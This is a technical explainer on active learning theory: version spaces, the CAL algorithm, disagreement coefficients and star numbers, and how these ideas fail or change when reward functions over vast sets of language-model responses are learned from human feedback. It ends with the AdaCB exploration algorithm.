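# Version spaces for reward functions over very large sets of responses: why disagreement-based learning fails and what replaces it

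## What is a version space, and how does a learner use disagreement to choose what to label?

A version space is the set of hypotheses that fit everything a learning algorithm has observed so far. In machine learning, a program (the learner) starts with a fixed set of candidate rules, called the hypothesis class, and looks for the one that accounts for its data. Each observation rules out some candidates, which removes them from the version space. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, developed the idea for Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy by keeping every rule consistent with its training examples and discarding those that conflicted with a new one.

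Version spaces are useful when labeling takes a lot of work. Recorded speech, for instance, is easy to collect, but a person needs hours to transcribe it. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples the person should label. The version space guides that choice because a label is useful only where the surviving hypotheses disagree about it.

For classification, the theory of this method is about thirty years old and fairly complete. Training a language model from human judgements is harder. Each hypothesis is then a reward function, which gives every text a real number for its quality, and the learner aims to write the best text it can. This section first states the classification method in full, because the difficulties are easiest to see by comparison with it.

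### Asking only where hypotheses disagree

Suppose a hypothesis class H consists of classifiers that label every input 0 or 1, and that one of them, h₀, is always right. After the learner has seen some labels, its version space V is the set of classifiers in H that match all of them. The disagreement region of V, written DIS(V), is the set of inputs on which at least two members of V give different labels. Outside DIS(V), all members of V give the same label, which is correct because h₀ is in V.

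Cohn, Atlas and Ladner turned this observation into an algorithm in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (1994). The algorithm, later named CAL after their initials, runs as follows.

1. Start with V equal to the whole class H.
2. Receive the next unlabelled input.
3. If every classifier in V gives it the same label, accept that label and move on, at no cost.
4. If two classifiers in V differ on it, ask for the true label and delete from V every classifier that got it wrong.
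5. When the budget of labels runs out, return any classifier still in V.

The learner loses no information by skipping these labels. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2015), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, point out that V is at every stage the same as the version space of a learner that requested every label, because a label that every classifier in V already predicts would have removed none of them. Each label that CAL does request removes at least one classifier.

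A single neural network's uncertainty takes less computation to measure than disagreement among all the hypotheses that fit the data, but it is a poor substitute. Cohn and colleagues gave an example in which a learner trained one network and requested labels wherever its output fell between a clear 0 and a clear 1. The inputs with label 1 formed two separate patches, and the initial random sample missed one of them. After ten rounds of querying, the learner had refined the border of the sampled patch but had requested no labels in the other. The network's output there was already clear, though many other networks that fit the same data would have labelled the area differently.

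A learner can rarely store every hypothesis in the version space. Cohn and colleagues instead used two networks, one that assigned the label 1 to as much of the input space as the data allowed and one that assigned it to as little as possible. They then requested labels for inputs where the two networks' outputs differed.

### Thresholds on the unit interval

The standard example has inputs drawn uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis is a cut-off, with inputs at or above it labelled 1 and inputs below it labelled 0. Say the true cut-off is 0.6.

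The first input is 0.30. There are possible cut-offs on both sides of it, so the learner asks for its label, gets 0, and deletes every cut-off at or below 0.30. The second input is 0.85. The learner asks again, gets 1, and deletes every cut-off above 0.85. The third is 0.12, which every surviving cut-off labels 0, so the learner doesn't ask. The surviving cut-offs disagree about the fourth input, 0.50, so the learner asks and gets 0. The remaining cut-offs are above 0.50 and no higher than 0.85.

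Only two labelled points matter here, the nearest one below the true cut-off and the nearest one above. The t-th input needs a label only if it lands between them, making it the nearest so far on its side. Among any t inputs, at most two are the nearest on their side. Because the inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the latest is one of those two is at most 2/t.

Adding 2/t over the first 10,000 inputs gives 19.6. The true expected number of labels is a little lower, because early on all the inputs may lie on the same side of the cut-off; for a cut-off at 0.6 it is about 18. With those 18 or so labels, the learner learns as much as if it had all 10,000. The remaining gap has an average width of about 2/10,000, and any cut-off inside it mislabels a share of future inputs no larger than the gap's width. Continuing to 100,000 inputs would require fewer than five more labels on average.

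Binary search through the same 10,000 inputs, once sorted, needs only 14 labels, but it requires the hypotheses to lie along a line. CAL can run on any hypothesis class, though it may not save many labels.

### What decides the saving

After a few labels, the classifiers left in V may all have low error. If their errors fall on mostly the same inputs, the disagreement region is small and CAL will skip most inputs. But the region can stay large if each classifier errs on different inputs. The disagreement coefficient measures how large the region can be relative to the classifiers' error.

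Define the distance between two classifiers as the probability that they label a random input differently, and let B(h₀, r) be the ball of all classifiers in H within distance r of the truth. The disagreement coefficient θ is the largest value of

P(DIS(B(h₀, r))) / r

over all radii r above the error the learner is willing to accept. For thresholds, the ball of radius r holds the cut-offs within r of the true one. They disagree on an interval of length 2r at most, so θ is 2.

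The lecture notes *Active Learning* by Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010) use a batch version of CAL to show why a small θ means few labels. Let Δ be the probability of the current disagreement region. The surviving classifiers can be wrong only inside this region, so one with overall error above Δ/(2θ) must be wrong on more than a fraction 1/(2θ) of it. If the learner labels k random inputs from the region, such a classifier survives with probability at most e^(−k/(2θ)). With k somewhat above 2θ times the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, the batch very probably eliminates all such classifiers. The remaining classifiers are then within distance Δ/(2θ) of the truth, so by the definition of θ their disagreement region has probability at most θ · Δ/(2θ) = Δ/2. Each batch therefore at least halves the region's probability, and the learner needs about log₂(1/ε) batches to reach error ε.

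With 1,001 evenly spaced cut-offs, a target error of 0.1 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the batch argument gives ten batches of 56 labels, or 560 in all. The usual bound for a passive learner, which labels every input it receives, is the logarithm of (number of hypotheses ÷ failure chance), divided by the target error, or about 11,500 labels here. Jamieson, Cano and colleagues (2018) prove this bound in *Binary Classification*. Both figures are loose upper bounds, but the gap between them widens quickly as the target error shrinks.

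The coefficient θ can also be very large. Suppose m hypotheses each differ from the true one on a single input, a different input for each, and these m inputs are equally likely. Each hypothesis has an error of only 1/m, but together they disagree with the true one on every input, so θ equals m. The learner can rule them out only one at a time.

The star number measures how far a class allows this pattern to go. Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, define it as the largest s for which there are s inputs, a central classifier and s others, such that each of the others disagrees with the central one on exactly one input, a different input for each. Thresholds have star number 2, since moving the cut-off past a point also moves it past every nearer point on that side. For intervals, where the label is 1 between two end points and 0 elsewhere, the star number is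 infinite, because any number of points can each have a tiny interval that contains no other point. Requiring every interval to have width at least w reduces it to about 2/w. The star number is also infinite for straight lines that divide a plane, because however many points are placed on a circle, a line can separate each one from the rest.

Hanneke and Yang proved that, for target error ε, the largest value the disagreement coefficient θ can take over all input distributions and all possible truths is the smaller of the star number s and 1/ε. θ reaches this value when the probability is spread evenly over the s points of a star and the centre is the truth, as in the example of the m rivals. Showing that no distribution gives a larger value takes a proof.

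They also showed that the star number s determines how the number of labels grows for every learner that picks from randomly drawn inputs, including CAL. When s is finite, such a learner needs a number of labels that grows only with log(1/ε). When s is infinite, it needs on the order of 1/ε labels for some distributions, the same as a passive learner. Finite star numbers are uncommon, so guarantees that hold for every distribution rarely improve on passive learning.

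The worst case may not arise in practice, because the actual input distribution may be easier. For lines and planes through the origin, with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in k dimensions, θ grows only like √k. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) covers many more distributions. It shows that, for the same separators, the label count grows with log(1/ε) under any distribution that gives zero probability to every plane through the origin and positive probability to every range of directions taken together with its mirror image. If either condition is dropped, some distributions require 1/ε labels. Even when both hold, the saving can require an enormous supply of unlabelled inputs. For any supply fixed in advance, some distribution that meets both conditions still forces the passive rate.

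A membership query lets the learner ask for the label of an input it has made up. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares the effect of these queries on the two classes with infinite star number. For lines in the plane, they allow something like binary search, which reduces the number of labels needed from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε). For intervals, they bring no such reduction. If exactly one of n points has the label 1 and the interval around it may be arbitrarily small, finding that point takes on the order of n queries, even if the learner can query any input.

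In all these results, success means that the classifier CAL returns has a low average error on inputs from the training distribution. Cohn and colleagues pointed out that any surviving classifier can be wrong only inside the disagreement region, so its average error is at most the region's probability, but it may be wrong on every input in the region.

### From labelling inputs to choosing responses

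In a different task, the learner has to write the text that gets scored instead of being given it. It receives a prompt, such as a request to explain a tax rule, and writes a response. Someone scores only that response, and then the next prompt arrives.

Theorists call this a contextual bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a player who pulls one lever learns what that lever pays and nothing about the others. The prompt is the context and the response is the action, or arm. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses these terms to describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. The set of actions is extremely large because, as *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) defines it, it contains every output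 the model can generate in reply to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10^470 responses that are 100 pieces long.

Write R(x, a) for the true reward of response a to prompt x. In round t the prompt is x_t, the learner answers with a_t, and it sees R(x_t, a_t) plus some random error. The usual measure of failure is regret, the total reward lost compared with always giving the best response:

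Regret(T) = sum over t = 1, …, T of [ max over a of R(x_t, a) − R(x_t, a_t) ].

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Papers on language models often use variants of regret. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026), for example, compares policies by their reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

The hypotheses are now reward functions, and nearly all the theory assumes realizability, meaning that the true function R belongs to the class the learner considers. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the simplest version of this assumption, that a finite class of rewards contains the true one. CAL also requires h₀ to be in the learner's class, because otherwise its deletion step could remove the best classifier available.

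Huang, Salgia and Zhao (2019) explain in *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* that when labels are noisy, a single inconsistent label is not enough to rule out a hypothesis, and a learner that deletes hypotheses too readily may permanently lose the best one. In classification, an algorithm called A² (for "agnostic active") therefore deletes a classifier only when even an optimistic estimate of its error is higher than a pessimistic estimate of some other classifier's error. For reward functions with noisy data, a confidence set takes the place of the version space. It contains every function in the class whose fit to the data is within a set margin of the best fit.

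People often find it easier to say which of two texts is better than to score either one. So the learner shows a person two responses, a and b, and sees only which one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the person prefers a with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d = R(x, a) − R(x, b) is the difference in their rewards. Equal rewards give an even chance. If rewards run from 0 to 1, as they do in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, the person prefers the best possible response to the worst only 73 per cent of the time, and prefers a response whose reward is 0.1 higher 52.5 per cent of the time.

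The argument for CAL relies on features of classification, including discrete labels. When two classifiers give an input different labels, the correct label always refutes at least one of them. Reward functions, however, return real numbers, and two of them can differ by 0.001 on almost every text, so saying that they disagree means little without a threshold for how large a difference counts.

CAL's inputs also came from a fixed distribution outside the learner's control. That distribution gave the disagreement region a probability, which the halving argument used at every step. Prompts still come from a fixed distribution, but the learner chooses the responses, and its choices change as it learns. So no fixed distribution over responses determines how much each part of the disagreement region matters.

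Finally, the goal was a low average error. A region of probability ε can add at most ε to a classifier's error, so CAL can safely stop with some disagreement left. But the highest-reward response to a prompt may be a single text that random sampling would almost never produce.

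## What happens to the region of disagreement when hypotheses return numbers?

Linear functions are the simplest reward functions to study. Suppose each prompt x and response a has d measured features, written φ(x, a), such as the response's length or the number of sources it cites. A linear reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

f_w(x, a) = w₁φ₁(x, a) + … + w_dφ_d(x, a), or ⟨w, φ(x, a)⟩ for short.

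Two such functions with different weights w and v give a response the same reward only when ⟨w − v, φ(x, a)⟩ = 0. The feature vectors that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which is a line through the origin if there are two features and a plane through the origin if there are three. If the distribution of the features has a density, every hyperplane has probability zero. So the two functions disagree on a random response with probability 1, however close their weights are.

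CAL therefore skips nothing as long as two hypotheses survive. If the scores contain no error, it still needs few of them, because the exact rewards of d responses with linearly independent features give d equations for the d unknown weights, and only the true weights solve them. The disagreement region has probability 1 until the last of those scores arrives and then drops to 0, rather than shrinking gradually as the halving argument requires. The disagreement coefficient θ from classification does not reveal this problem. Every wrong function is at distance 1 from the truth, so any ball of smaller radius around the truth contains only the truth, and θ takes the favorable value of 1.

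Many non-linear reward functions behave the same way. A function is real-analytic if it matches a power series around every point. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) gives a short proof that such a function, on a connected region, is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. The difference between two analytic reward functions is also analytic, so the two either agree everywhere or disagree almost everywhere. This result applies to transformers, the networks behind current language models, because they are real-analytic. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves this and checks that the activation functions in modern models meet the proof's condition.

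Texts are discrete, so their features do not strictly have a density, but the theorem also applies to the networks' weights. For any one text, the pairs of weight settings that give it exactly equal rewards have volume zero, provided the weights affect its reward at all. There are countably many texts, and a countable union of sets of volume zero has volume zero, so almost every pair of transformer reward models disagrees on every text. Decision trees are an exception, since two trees can return the same number across a whole region.

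### Noisy scores and the confidence set

Scores from people contain error, so after more than d of them there will usually be no linear function that matches every one exactly. The learner therefore needs a confidence set in place of the version space. Write y_s for the score in round s. The usual measure of fit is the total squared error,

L_t(f) = sum over s < t of (f(x_s, a_s) − y_s)²,

and the confidence set in round t is

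F_t = { f in F : L_t(f) ≤ min over g in F of L_t(g) + β }.

The margin β has to be large enough to keep the true reward function R in the set. To see how large, compare the error of some wrong function f with the error of R. Expanding the squares gives

L_t(f) − L_t(R) = D − 2N.

Here D is the sum of (f − R)² over the past responses, so it measures how wrong f has been. N is the sum of the noise terms, each multiplied by f − R. If the noise has standard deviation σ, then N has standard deviation σ√D. A wrong function can fit better than R by chance while D is small, but this becomes less likely as D grows, because D grows faster than σ√D.

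Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, turned this into a bound that holds in all rounds at once, even though the learner picks each response in the light of earlier scores. For any fixed f, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L_t(f) ≥ L_t(R) + D/2 − 4σ² log(1/δ).

Applying the bound to each of the |F| functions, with δ/|F| in place of δ, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, no function beats R by more than 4σ² log(|F|/δ). Setting the margin β to this value therefore keeps R in the confidence set throughout, with the same probability.

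With a million reward functions, scores between 0 and 1 (for which σ = 1/2 is always enough) and a 1 per cent chance of failure, β is 18.4 for any number of rounds. The same inequality limits D to 4β, or about 74, for every function in the set. After 10,000 scores, each function still in the set therefore has a root mean square error of at most 0.086 on the responses given so far. A function that is wrong by 0.1 on every response must leave the set within about 7,400 scores, but one that is wrong by 0.001 may stay for about 74 million.

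If the weights can vary continuously, the class is infinite. Russo and Van Roy cover such a class with a finite grid. For linear functions, the logarithm of the grid's size is proportional to d, and the margin in round t is of order d log(t/δ). The set then contains a solid region of weights around the best fit in every round and never narrows to a single function, so the disagreement region, as defined for classifiers, always has probability 1.

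Russo and Van Roy's own confidence set differs slightly from F_t. For a finite class, it contains the functions whose squared differences from the best-fitting function, summed over past responses, are at most 8σ² log(|F|/δ). Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, use this set for learners that sample from a range of good outputs, as language models do. They set the limit at 8σ² log(2|F|T) for T rounds.

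### Counting only differences above a size Δ

Most of this permanent disagreement is harmless. For example, adding 0.001 to every reward gives a function that disagrees with the original on every text but still ranks the same response first. Pairwise comparisons could not detect the change. More generally, suppose f is within Δ of the true reward for every response to a prompt, and the learner gives the response that f ranks first. At worst, f overrates that response by Δ and underrates the best one by Δ, so the learner loses at most 2Δ. Differences need not count as disagreement if the learner can tolerate the loss they cause.

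*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) took an early step in this direction by defining a disagreement coefficient that uses the average size of the largest difference in loss instead of the probability of disagreement, so a tiny difference adds only a tiny amount. The paper shows that this coefficient grows no faster than √d for linear functions when the loss has a slope between two positive limits and the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere, and the bound depends on that uniform distribution.

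Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, set an explicit threshold instead. Their value function disagreement coefficient, θ_val(Δ₀, ε₀), is the largest value of

(Δ²/ε²) · P( some f in F has |f(x, a) − R(x, a)| > Δ and ‖f − R‖ ≤ ε )

over all Δ > Δ₀, all ε > ε₀ and all policies p. A policy is a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. In the formula, the prompt x comes from its fixed distribution and the response a from p. The distance ‖f − R‖ is the root mean square difference between f and R over the same random prompts and responses.

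The condition ‖f − R‖ ≤ ε defines a ball around the true reward R, as B(h₀, r) did around the true classifier, but distance now measures how large the errors typically are, not how often they occur. The probability P is the share of responses on which at least one function in the ball is wrong by more than Δ.

By Chebyshev's inequality, a single function with root mean square error ε can be wrong by more than Δ on at most a fraction ε²/Δ² of responses. Because of the factor Δ²/ε², the coefficient compares the region where at least one function in the ball is wrong by more than Δ with the largest such region that one function could have. The coefficient is at most 1 if all the functions make their large errors on the same responses, but it can be huge if they make them on different responses.

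The coefficient is the largest value over all p, so a bound on it still applies when the learner changes how it chooses responses. The floors Δ₀ and ε₀ exclude scales too small to matter.

### Why the coefficient is at most d for linear rewards

For linear functions, Foster and colleagues prove that θ_val never exceeds the number of features. Let u = w − w* be the difference between a function's weights and the true ones, and write φ for the features of a random prompt and response. Let Σ be the matrix of average products E[φφᵀ]. The squared distance between the two functions is then uᵀΣu, which is at most ε² inside the ball. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

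⟨u, φ⟩² ≤ (uᵀΣu)(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) ≤ ε² · φᵀΣ⁻¹φ.

So if any function in the ball is wrong by more than Δ at φ, the number φᵀΣ⁻¹φ must exceed Δ²/ε². This number no longer depends on which function it was, so one condition covers the whole ball. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds a level with probability at most its average divided by that level, so

P ≤ (ε²/Δ²) · E[φᵀΣ⁻¹φ] = (ε²/Δ²) · trace(Σ⁻¹Σ) = (ε²/Δ²) · d.

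Multiplying by Δ²/ε² leaves d. If Σ has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse works too, and the trace can only be smaller. The proof assumes nothing about the distribution of prompts or the policy, so it applies to discrete texts as well as to smooth features.

With ten features and a root mean square error of at most 0.01, the functions in the ball can have errors above a threshold of 0.1 on at most 10 per cent of responses. Halving the root mean square error to 0.005 reduces this to 2.5 per cent. The region of disagreement therefore again shrinks as the fit improves, though without the threshold it would still contain every response.

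The bound also extends to a linear score that passes through a fixed increasing curve. If the curve's slope stays between c and C, the coefficient is at most (C/c)²d. For a logistic curve and scores between −5 and 5, the slope ranges from 0.0066 to 0.25, so the bound weakens from d to about 1,400d.

### Disagreement about which response is best

A learner that only has to choose good responses could ignore the predicted numbers and count two functions as disagreeing only when they rank different responses first. Foster and colleagues study this version under the name policy disagreement coefficient. It is θ from classification with policies in place of classifiers, so its ball contains the policies that differ from the best one on at most a fraction ε of prompts.

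For linear rewards, this coefficient is small only when the distribution is regular. With two responses, it grows like √d log(1/ε) if the features follow a standardized log-concave distribution, such as a normal distribution with equal spread in all directions. For badly placed discrete points, the coefficient can be as large as the number of points.

An example shows how much the two coefficients can differ. Place 100 prompts evenly around a circle and give each one two responses, A and B. Response A always has reward 0.5, and every function in the class predicts this correctly. Response B always has a true reward of 0.4, and its predicted reward is a linear function of a constant and the prompt's two coordinates. A line can separate any point on a circle from the others, so for each prompt, some function in the class predicts a reward for B just above 0.5 at that prompt and below 0.5 at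 the other 99. Each of these 100 functions picks the wrong response at a different prompt, so together they cover every prompt. The policy coefficient is 100, and with 1,000 prompts it would be 1,000.

The rivals' predictions are much further from the truth than their choices are. A linear function can't rise by 0.1 at one point of the circle and stay the same everywhere else. Even the rival with the smallest error has a root mean square error of 0.1/√3, or about 0.058, across the hundred prompts. With Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.058, the value function coefficient is 3, which equals the upper bound for three features, and adding prompts does not increase it. A learner that sees scores can rule out a rival even at prompts where the rival chooses correctly.

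### A star number with a scale

The star number from classification has a counterpart with a threshold Δ. Foster and colleagues define it as the length of the longest list of prompt–response pairs in which every pair i has a function f_i in the class that differs from R by more than Δ at pair i, while its squared differences from R at all the other pairs add up to at most Δ². This loosens the original definition, which required exact agreement at the other points.

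They also constructed a class in which this number is tiny but the star number of the induced policies is arbitrarily large. There are n prompts with two responses each. In one instance, the true reward is 0.2 for the first response and 0.4 for the second, so the second is always better. Rival i also gives the second response 0.4, but it gives the first response 0.6 on prompt i and 0 on every other prompt. Rival i therefore chooses wrongly only on prompt i, and the star number for policies is n.

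But rival i is also wrong by 0.2 about the first response on every other prompt, and each of these errors adds 0.04 to the sum. No rival is wrong by more than 0.4, so the allowance Δ² must be below 0.16, and the errors on four other prompts already add up to 0.16. Foster and colleagues state this result as a star number of at most 5 for any n. If there is little noise, a few scores for the first response, on any prompts, are enough to distinguish the true reward function from nearly all the rivals.

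For every distribution of prompts and every policy, θ_val is at most four times the square of the scale-sensitive star number. Foster and colleagues suspect that the square is unnecessary. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) points out that the eluder dimension, a similar count in which only earlier points on the list matter, is never smaller than the star number and can be far larger. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses the same coefficient in active learning and bounds it above by the same two quantities.

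A small star number does not make a class easy to learn. For classifiers, the star number is at least the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class is. This no longer holds with a threshold, so a very rich class can have a small star number. Its richness then affects learning through the margin β, which grows with the logarithm of the number of functions.

The threshold also doesn't protect against functions that differ from the truth on a single text. Suppose a class contains m functions, each of which adds 0.5 to the true reward of a different text and changes nothing else. Under a policy that picks evenly among these m texts, each function has a squared distance of 0.25/m from the truth. But for every text, one of the functions is wrong by 0.5, so the coefficient is m. This problem affects any reward model flexible enough to change one text's reward alone. Linear functions of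 a few features avoid it because changing the reward of one text also changes the rewards of others.

### What the squared-distance ball gained

Version spaces built from regression predate this coefficient. In *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification*, Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues (2017) studied a task in which each of an input's K possible labels has its own cost. For example, filing a news story under a related topic has a lower cost than filing it under an unrelated one. Their algorithm, COAL, learns to predict the cost of every label and chooses the label with the lowest prediction. For each label, it keeps the cost functions whose average squared error after i examples is within a tolerance of order 1/i of the best. This corresponds to a roughly constant margin in total squared error, like β.

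COAL computes the lowest and highest cost that the surviving functions allow for each label. It queries a label's true cost only if the range between the two exceeds 1/√i and the label could still have the lowest cost. Suppose the possible costs are 0.1 to 0.3 for the first label, 0.2 to 0.5 for the second and 0.6 to 1.0 for the third. The third label has the widest range, but COAL doesn't query it because even its lowest possible cost is above the first label's highest. A rule based on range alone would have queried the third label first. On a collection of Reuters news stories, COAL reached a lower test cost than a passive learner while making one-sixteenth as many queries.

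The analysis of COAL uses disagreement coefficients that already include a threshold on the range. However, they are defined over an excess-risk ball, which contains the functions whose choices cost at most r more, on average, than the best choices, regardless of how accurately those functions predict costs. The coefficient for the number of inputs with a query is the largest value, over ψ and r, of ψ/r times the probability that, on a random input, some label has a range above ψ within the ball and the functions in the ball disagree about whether that label has the lowest cost.

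In the hundred-prompt example, let each cost be one minus the reward. Each rival chooses a response that is worse by 0.1 on one prompt in a hundred, so its excess risk is only 0.001. A ball of that radius contains all hundred rivals, and on every prompt at least one of them differs from the true cost of B by slightly more than 0.1. The coefficient is therefore at least 0.1/0.001 = 100, and it grows with the number of prompts even though the functions are linear in three features. The threshold alone does not solve the problem, because the ball still contains functions with low excess risk but inaccurate cost predictions.

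Measuring the ball by squared distance removes those functions. Foster and colleagues describe this change as critical because it lets the scale-sensitive star number bound the coefficient and keeps the coefficient at d or below for linear classes under any distribution. Their algorithm, AdaCB, keeps the idea behind COAL's second condition by considering only responses that some function in the confidence set ranks first. But both algorithms need a finite list of labels or responses, and their guarantees get worse as that list grows.

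## Why is rare disagreement no longer safe when the learner chooses from a vast set of texts?

A classifier can tolerate some disagreement about rare inputs, but a learner looking for the best response can't, because that response may be extremely rare. The difference can be large even when the reward functions are very simple.

### One paying response among 10^470

Suppose a single prompt's possible responses are all texts of exactly 100 word-pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are N = 50,000^100 of them, or about 10^470. The class contains N reward functions, where function i gives response i a reward of 1 and every other response 0. One of these functions is the true one, and scores contain no error. In *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy use this class, with n actions, to distinguish predicting rewards from finding the best action.

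The class has a Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of only 1, so it is very simple by the standard measure of richness. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which a class of 0–1 functions can produce every possible pattern of labels. A single response can have reward 0 or 1, depending on the function, so the class produces every pattern on one response. It can't do so on a pair, because no function gives two responses a reward of 1.

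Prediction is just as easy. If the learner picks function j without looking at any data and the true function is i, the two differ only on responses i and j. The learner's prediction on a uniformly random response is therefore wrong with probability at most 2/N.

Finding the rewarded response is much harder. Each query that returns 0 rules out only one function. Every untried response still gets a reward of 1 from one remaining function and 0 from the others, so all untried responses remain in dispute. The learner may need N − 1 queries before only one response is left. If it tries responses in random order, it needs (N + 1)/2 on average, counting the query that finds the rewarded one. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives the same figure as the best that any learner can guarantee. A learner that had tried a billion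 responses every second since the Big Bang would have found the right one with a probability of about one in 10^443.

Every failed round also adds 1 to the regret. Russo and Van Roy describe a continuous version with one response for each number between 0 and 1, where the one rewarded response is chosen uniformly at random. Any algorithm's expected regret over T rounds is then T, the same as if it never learned anything.

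If each score ruled out half of the remaining functions, 1,561 scores would be enough to find the response with reward 1. A single score of 1 would settle the reward of every other response at once. But the learner almost always gets a 0, which rules out only one function in 10^470. Russo and Van Roy trace the low VC dimension to this asymmetry between scores. The dimension is low because a score could settle the rewards of other responses, but a learner that explores needs some assurance that its scores will be informative.

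The large number of texts does not cause the problem by itself. Suppose instead that the reward is the share of the 100 positions in which a response matches some hidden text. There are as many responses and reward functions as before, but the learner can now find the hidden text by changing one word-piece at a time and watching whether the score rises or falls. This takes at most 50,000 tries per position, or about 5 million in all.

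### The disagreement coefficient of this class

We can treat the functions in the earlier class, each of which rewards exactly one response, as classifiers of uniformly random responses. Any two of them are at distance 2/N, so a ball around the true function contains only that function if its radius is below 2/N, and the whole class otherwise. The disagreement region of the whole class is the set of all responses, which has probability 1, so the ratio in the definition of θ is 1/r for every radius r ≥ 2/N.

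The ratio is largest at r = 2/N, where it equals N/2. But if an error of 1 per cent is acceptable, only radii above 0.01 matter, and there the ratio stays below 100. So θ is at most 100 at that scale, whether there are a million responses or 10^470.

Results by Hanneke and Yang explain why N drops out. With a VC dimension of 1 and a star number of N − 1, the number of labels needed under the worst input distribution is between 1/ε and (1/ε) log(1/ε), up to constant factors. At ε = 0.01, these bounds are 100 and 460. The hard distributions put about 1 per cent of the probability on each of about a hundred texts, so the learner has to check them. If the probability is spread more thinly, each text has a probability below the allowed error, and the learner can ignore them all.

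To be sure which response is rewarded, the learner would need an error below 2/N. At that scale θ is N/2, which is about the average number of queries the search takes. The classification theory is therefore correct at both scales, but its guarantee at scale 0.01 is about error averaged over responses, while the learner needs to find the response with the highest reward.

### Average error and largest error

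The same gap appears with other reward functions. If a reward function has an average absolute error of ε on random responses, its error on a response with probability p can be as large as ε/p. With an average error of 0.001 and a response that comes up once in a million samples, this limit is 1,000, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1 because the error can't exceed 1 anyway. The limit is much more useful when the base model already gives good texts a fairly high probability, as a later section explains.

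Choosing the top-ranked response makes the problem worse because it selects for errors. Suppose a fitted reward function is correct on all but one in a billion texts, and gives each of those exceptions a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0. Its average error is only 10^-9. But if every other text gets a reward below 1, the top-ranked response is always one of the exceptions. There are about 10^461 of them, too many for the learner to eliminate by trying them one at a time.

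Lattimore and colleagues draw this contrast for rewards that are approximately linear in known features. A least-squares fit to randomly sampled actions has a low expected squared error on another action from the same distribution. The largest error over all actions can be much higher, because some of those actions may almost never appear in samples from that distribution.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study the problem for reward models in reinforcement learning. They use the term error-regret mismatch for a reward model that has low error on the data distribution but leads to a policy with large regret. They attribute the mismatch mainly to the distribution shift that commonly occurs as the policy is optimized. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, but how low is sufficient depends on the case.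 In the class where each function rewards only one response, under uniform sampling, the error must be below 2/N, which only the true function achieves.

### Rare prompts and rare responses

The learner chooses the responses but not the prompts, so rarity means something different for each. Disagreement about rare prompts is as harmless as it was in classification. If the learner gives bad responses only to prompts with a combined probability of 0.001, and rewards range from 0 to 1, it loses at most 0.001 per round on average.

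A response's probability under a sampling distribution sets no such limit. If the best response to a common prompt is a text that sampling would never produce, the learner misses its reward every time that prompt arrives. So measuring the disagreement region by its probability makes sense over prompts but works poorly over responses. The confidence set's guarantee still holds however the learner chooses its responses.

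The policy disagreement coefficient measures disagreement over prompts only, and Foster and colleagues note that it equals 1 when there is a single prompt. The class with one rewarded response therefore has the most favourable coefficient possible. Their regret bound instead accounts for the difficulty of the search through a factor of A, the number of responses. This factor comes from the way their algorithm, AdaCB, explores.

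### How AdaCB explores

AdaCB works in epochs that end at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. At the start of each epoch, it does the following:

1. Fit a reward function f̂ to all the scores so far by least squares.
2. Form the confidence set, using scores up to the middle of the previous epoch.
3. Use the prompts from the second half of that epoch to estimate how much the functions in the set still disagree, and set a learning rate γ accordingly.

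When a prompt arrives, AdaCB lists its candidates, the responses that some function in the confidence set ranks first. If there is only one candidate, AdaCB gives that response. Otherwise it picks a candidate at random by a rule called inverse gap weighting. With K candidates, of which â has the highest predicted reward, the probability of any other candidate a is

p(a) = 1 / (K + γ · [f̂(x, â) − f̂(x, a)]),

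and â gets the remaining probability.

Suppose the three candidates have predicted rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and γ is 100. The second then has probability 1/13 (7.7 per cent), the third 1/43 (2.3 per cent), and the first the remaining 90 per cent. If γ were 0, all three would be equally likely, and as γ grows, the rule approaches always choosing the first. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts this with the older ε-greedy rule, which gives every action a probability of at least ε/A, even clearly bad ones.

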